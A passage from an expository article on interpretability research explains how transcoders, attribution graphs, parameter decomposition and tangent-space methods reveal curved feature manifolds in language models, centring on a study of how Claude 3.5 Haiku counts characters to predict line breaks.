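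Skipped steps could hide the manifolds that matter for a calculation. Llama appears to get the number 14 before it answers "six months after August", but a CLT might connect "six" and "August" directly to February, leaving out the number circles in between.

CLTs do preserve the weekday circle. A 2026 blog post describes giving Gemma 2 2B the calendar questions of Wurgaft and colleagues and applying a ready-made CLT to the activations at layer 20 of 26. When the latents' values were averaged by correct answer, they formed a ring in calendar order, which at first looked much cleaner than the ring in the raw activations. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that the latents' biases can remove whatever all seven days have in common. Once that shared part was also removed from the raw activations, the difference was much smaller, though the CLT still gave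 the tidiest pattern of neighbours.

The result is encouraging but unsurprising. An encoder starts by multiplying the activation by a matrix, which can stretch a ring into an oval but usually leaves the days in order. The ring appeared only after someone supplied weekday questions and sorted them by answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a CLT would reveal an unknown manifold.

### From attribution graphs to a curve

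An attribution graph combines these connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, and its edges measure how much each latent contributed to the others and to the predicted token. Anthropic's researchers published the method on the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, and several groups have since re-implemented it, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to explain why an attention layer draws on one earlier token and not another.

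Attribution graphs led to the most complete account so far of a language model using manifolds. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, decides where to break a line. To predict a newline in text with a maximum line width, a model has to work out that width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits. None of these numbers is in the input, which is only a sequence of tokens.

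In their main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line has to break. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the newlines in the right places with high probability.

They began with a dictionary of 10 million latents trained on several layers at once. In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt, latents for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line activated latents for approaching the limit. These, together with a latent for "aluminum" as the next word, activated a latent that predicted a newline.

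Two position latents were active on the last word. One fired roughly 35 to 55 characters into a line and the other roughly 45 to 65. When the researchers plotted every latent's average activity against the character count, they found ten with smooth, overlapping ranges that widened as the count increased. Two or three were active at a time. This suggested that the latents each covered part of the same curve.

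They averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages to see the curve itself. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The curve reconstructed from the ten latents alone was nearly the same, with slight kinks at the latents' directions.

The dictionary didn't capture this manifold by the standard of Bhalla and colleagues. By that standard, a curve in six dimensions should need only six latents, each useful along the whole curve. But ten latents for 150 counts is still a compact description, and far fewer than the hundreds of fragments in the Apollo example.

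Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve in much the same places. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence against runaway splitting here, and suggest that the start of the line anchors the division. A circle has no starting point. Gurnee and colleagues did see some splitting by line width, where three latents for counts of about 20 to 45 responded to different widths.

### What the geometry explained

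The graph showed that Haiku compares the character count with the line width, but not how. Attention heads, the units of an attention layer, do the comparison. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and takes the most information from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Here the query contains the character count, and the key at the last newline contains the line width. Haiku represents both numbers along curves of similar shape.

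Gurnee and colleagues found that the head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In an idealised version with a single circle, each character turns the point by an angle $\alpha$. For a count $i$, a width $k$ and a head with offset $\varepsilon$, the score is then

$$\cos\big(\alpha\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The dot product is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters are left. A head with an offset of 8 would respond most at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 92 on a 100-character line. If the model represented both numbers along straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line. The curvature lets the head compare them in one step.

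The curve also keeps neighbouring counts apart. The model would need some very long vectors to space 150 values clearly along a single direction, whereas a curve can bend through several dimensions and keep all the vectors at a similar length.

One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there were others, because a single head couldn't have produced that much curvature.

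Several heads jointly produce the character count too. Five heads in the first layer each contribute an almost straight piece, and the pieces add up to a curve that predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary scored a place that needed a newline above one that didn't about 91% of the time.

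### Three kinds of intervention

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether Haiku uses the curve by deleting the curve's subspace from an early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere.

They then changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. They did this at three early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters left.

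The last test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose and kept the line length the same, it drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of the next one. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that were highly disruptive were mostly code symbols or separators. The disruption correlated with how much attention a string drew away from the newline.

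Together these interventions provide stronger evidence than there is for any other manifold in a language model, because they cover both how Haiku builds the curve and how it uses it. But the substitutions used only averages for whole numbers of characters, so they don't show whether later layers respond smoothly between 42 and 43 or in steps, as they do between Monday and Tuesday.

### The dictionary came first

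The line-length study weakens the case for replacing dictionaries with circuits, because the nodes of its circuit came from a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried using only probes and patching, and made no progress. They didn't know that the line width and the character count were separate quantities, or that the model represents the width only at newlines.

They had also started with probes that look for a single direction, and the success of such a probe can be misleading. A linear probe predicted the character count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, from which someone might have concluded that the count lies along a straight line.

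The latents helped the researchers identify the right quantities, but reading examples of the text that activated each one wasn't enough. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line widths.

They call the burden of working with so many fragments a "complexity tax". The latents described the computation accurately, but much less simply than the geometry did. Finding the geometry, however, took researchers a lot of time and depended on quantities that people can easily measure. They would like methods that find such shapes automatically, which is also what people want from SAEs.

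### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition is a more radical way to start from the computation, because it splits up the model's weights and needs no dictionary of activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that writes the weights as a sum of components. Training pushes the components to be simple and each input to need as few of them as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that takes less compute and is more reliable on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

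This version, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for the current token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays on. A piece with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should stay the same regardless. Training chooses some values of $r_c$ at random and others to do as much damage as possible.

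This rule penalises VPD for cutting up a circle. Suppose a weight matrix copies the plane of the idealised weekday ring. Two pieces are enough, one for each axis. An SAE's loss would favour seven pieces, one for each day, with only Monday's piece active on Mondays. In VPD the other six pieces would count as unimportant on Mondays, so the output would have to stay the same if they were switched on. But with all seven on, the copy of Monday would be 3.5 times too long. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument for any mechanism that occupies a two-dimensional subspace.

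Their results support it. They varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But with transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

No one seems to have reported using parameter decomposition to find a feature manifold in a language model, though earlier versions of the method recovered known multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. A circle would need at least two of VPD's pieces, and someone would have to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for clustering pieces that are important on the same tokens, but they rarely used it. Grouping the pieces is much the same problem as grouping an SAE's latents, and a correct group would again identify only the plane containing the circle, not the circle itself.

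The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers switched off unimportant pieces, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8 to 27% of its training, depending on how they switched them off. A longer search could still find combinations of pieces that wrecked the output when switched off. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), VPD's pieces are uninterpretable in larger models. The paper proposes a successor that again bases its decomposition on activations.

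### Who chooses the behaviour?

Even a perfect circuit method would find only the manifolds involved in the behaviours that people study. Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaks and Feucht and colleagues chose calendar questions, and both groups had a good idea of which quantities the model would need. Clustering an SAE's latents covers everything the SAE has learned, but someone then has to look through thousands of plots.

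A program could help choose the behaviours to study. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud that grouped a model's predictions by their gradients, which show how the weights would have to change to improve each prediction. Predicting newlines in fixed-width text was one of the top 400 groups in a model with only 70 million parameters. Researchers could work through the list, although each item might take as long as the line-length study did.

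One could also use the computation to sort features without tracing a whole circuit. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, tried this on a small network that uses two circles to add numbers modulo 53 and also copies eight ordinary one-dimensional features. When a one-dimensional feature gets stronger, the activation moves along that feature's direction, whereas a point on a circle moves at right angles to the line from the centre. So if you know which ways an activation can move, you can separate its one-dimensional features from its circles.

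The researchers worked out the possible movements from the network's Jacobian. This separated copying from addition almost perfectly. Keeping only the part of each activation along these movements preserved copying and reduced addition to chance, and keeping only the rest did the reverse. When they estimated the movements from neighbouring activations instead, the results were noisier, as expected from the Apollo argument.

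They also trained a small SAE on this network. Of its 28 latents, 22 tiled the two circles and six represented the copied features, and the same measure distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. The measure could therefore pick out which latents to group before anyone looks at a plot. Unlike a language model, though, this network had nearly perfect circles and enough dimensions to keep everything at right angles, which made it an easy case.
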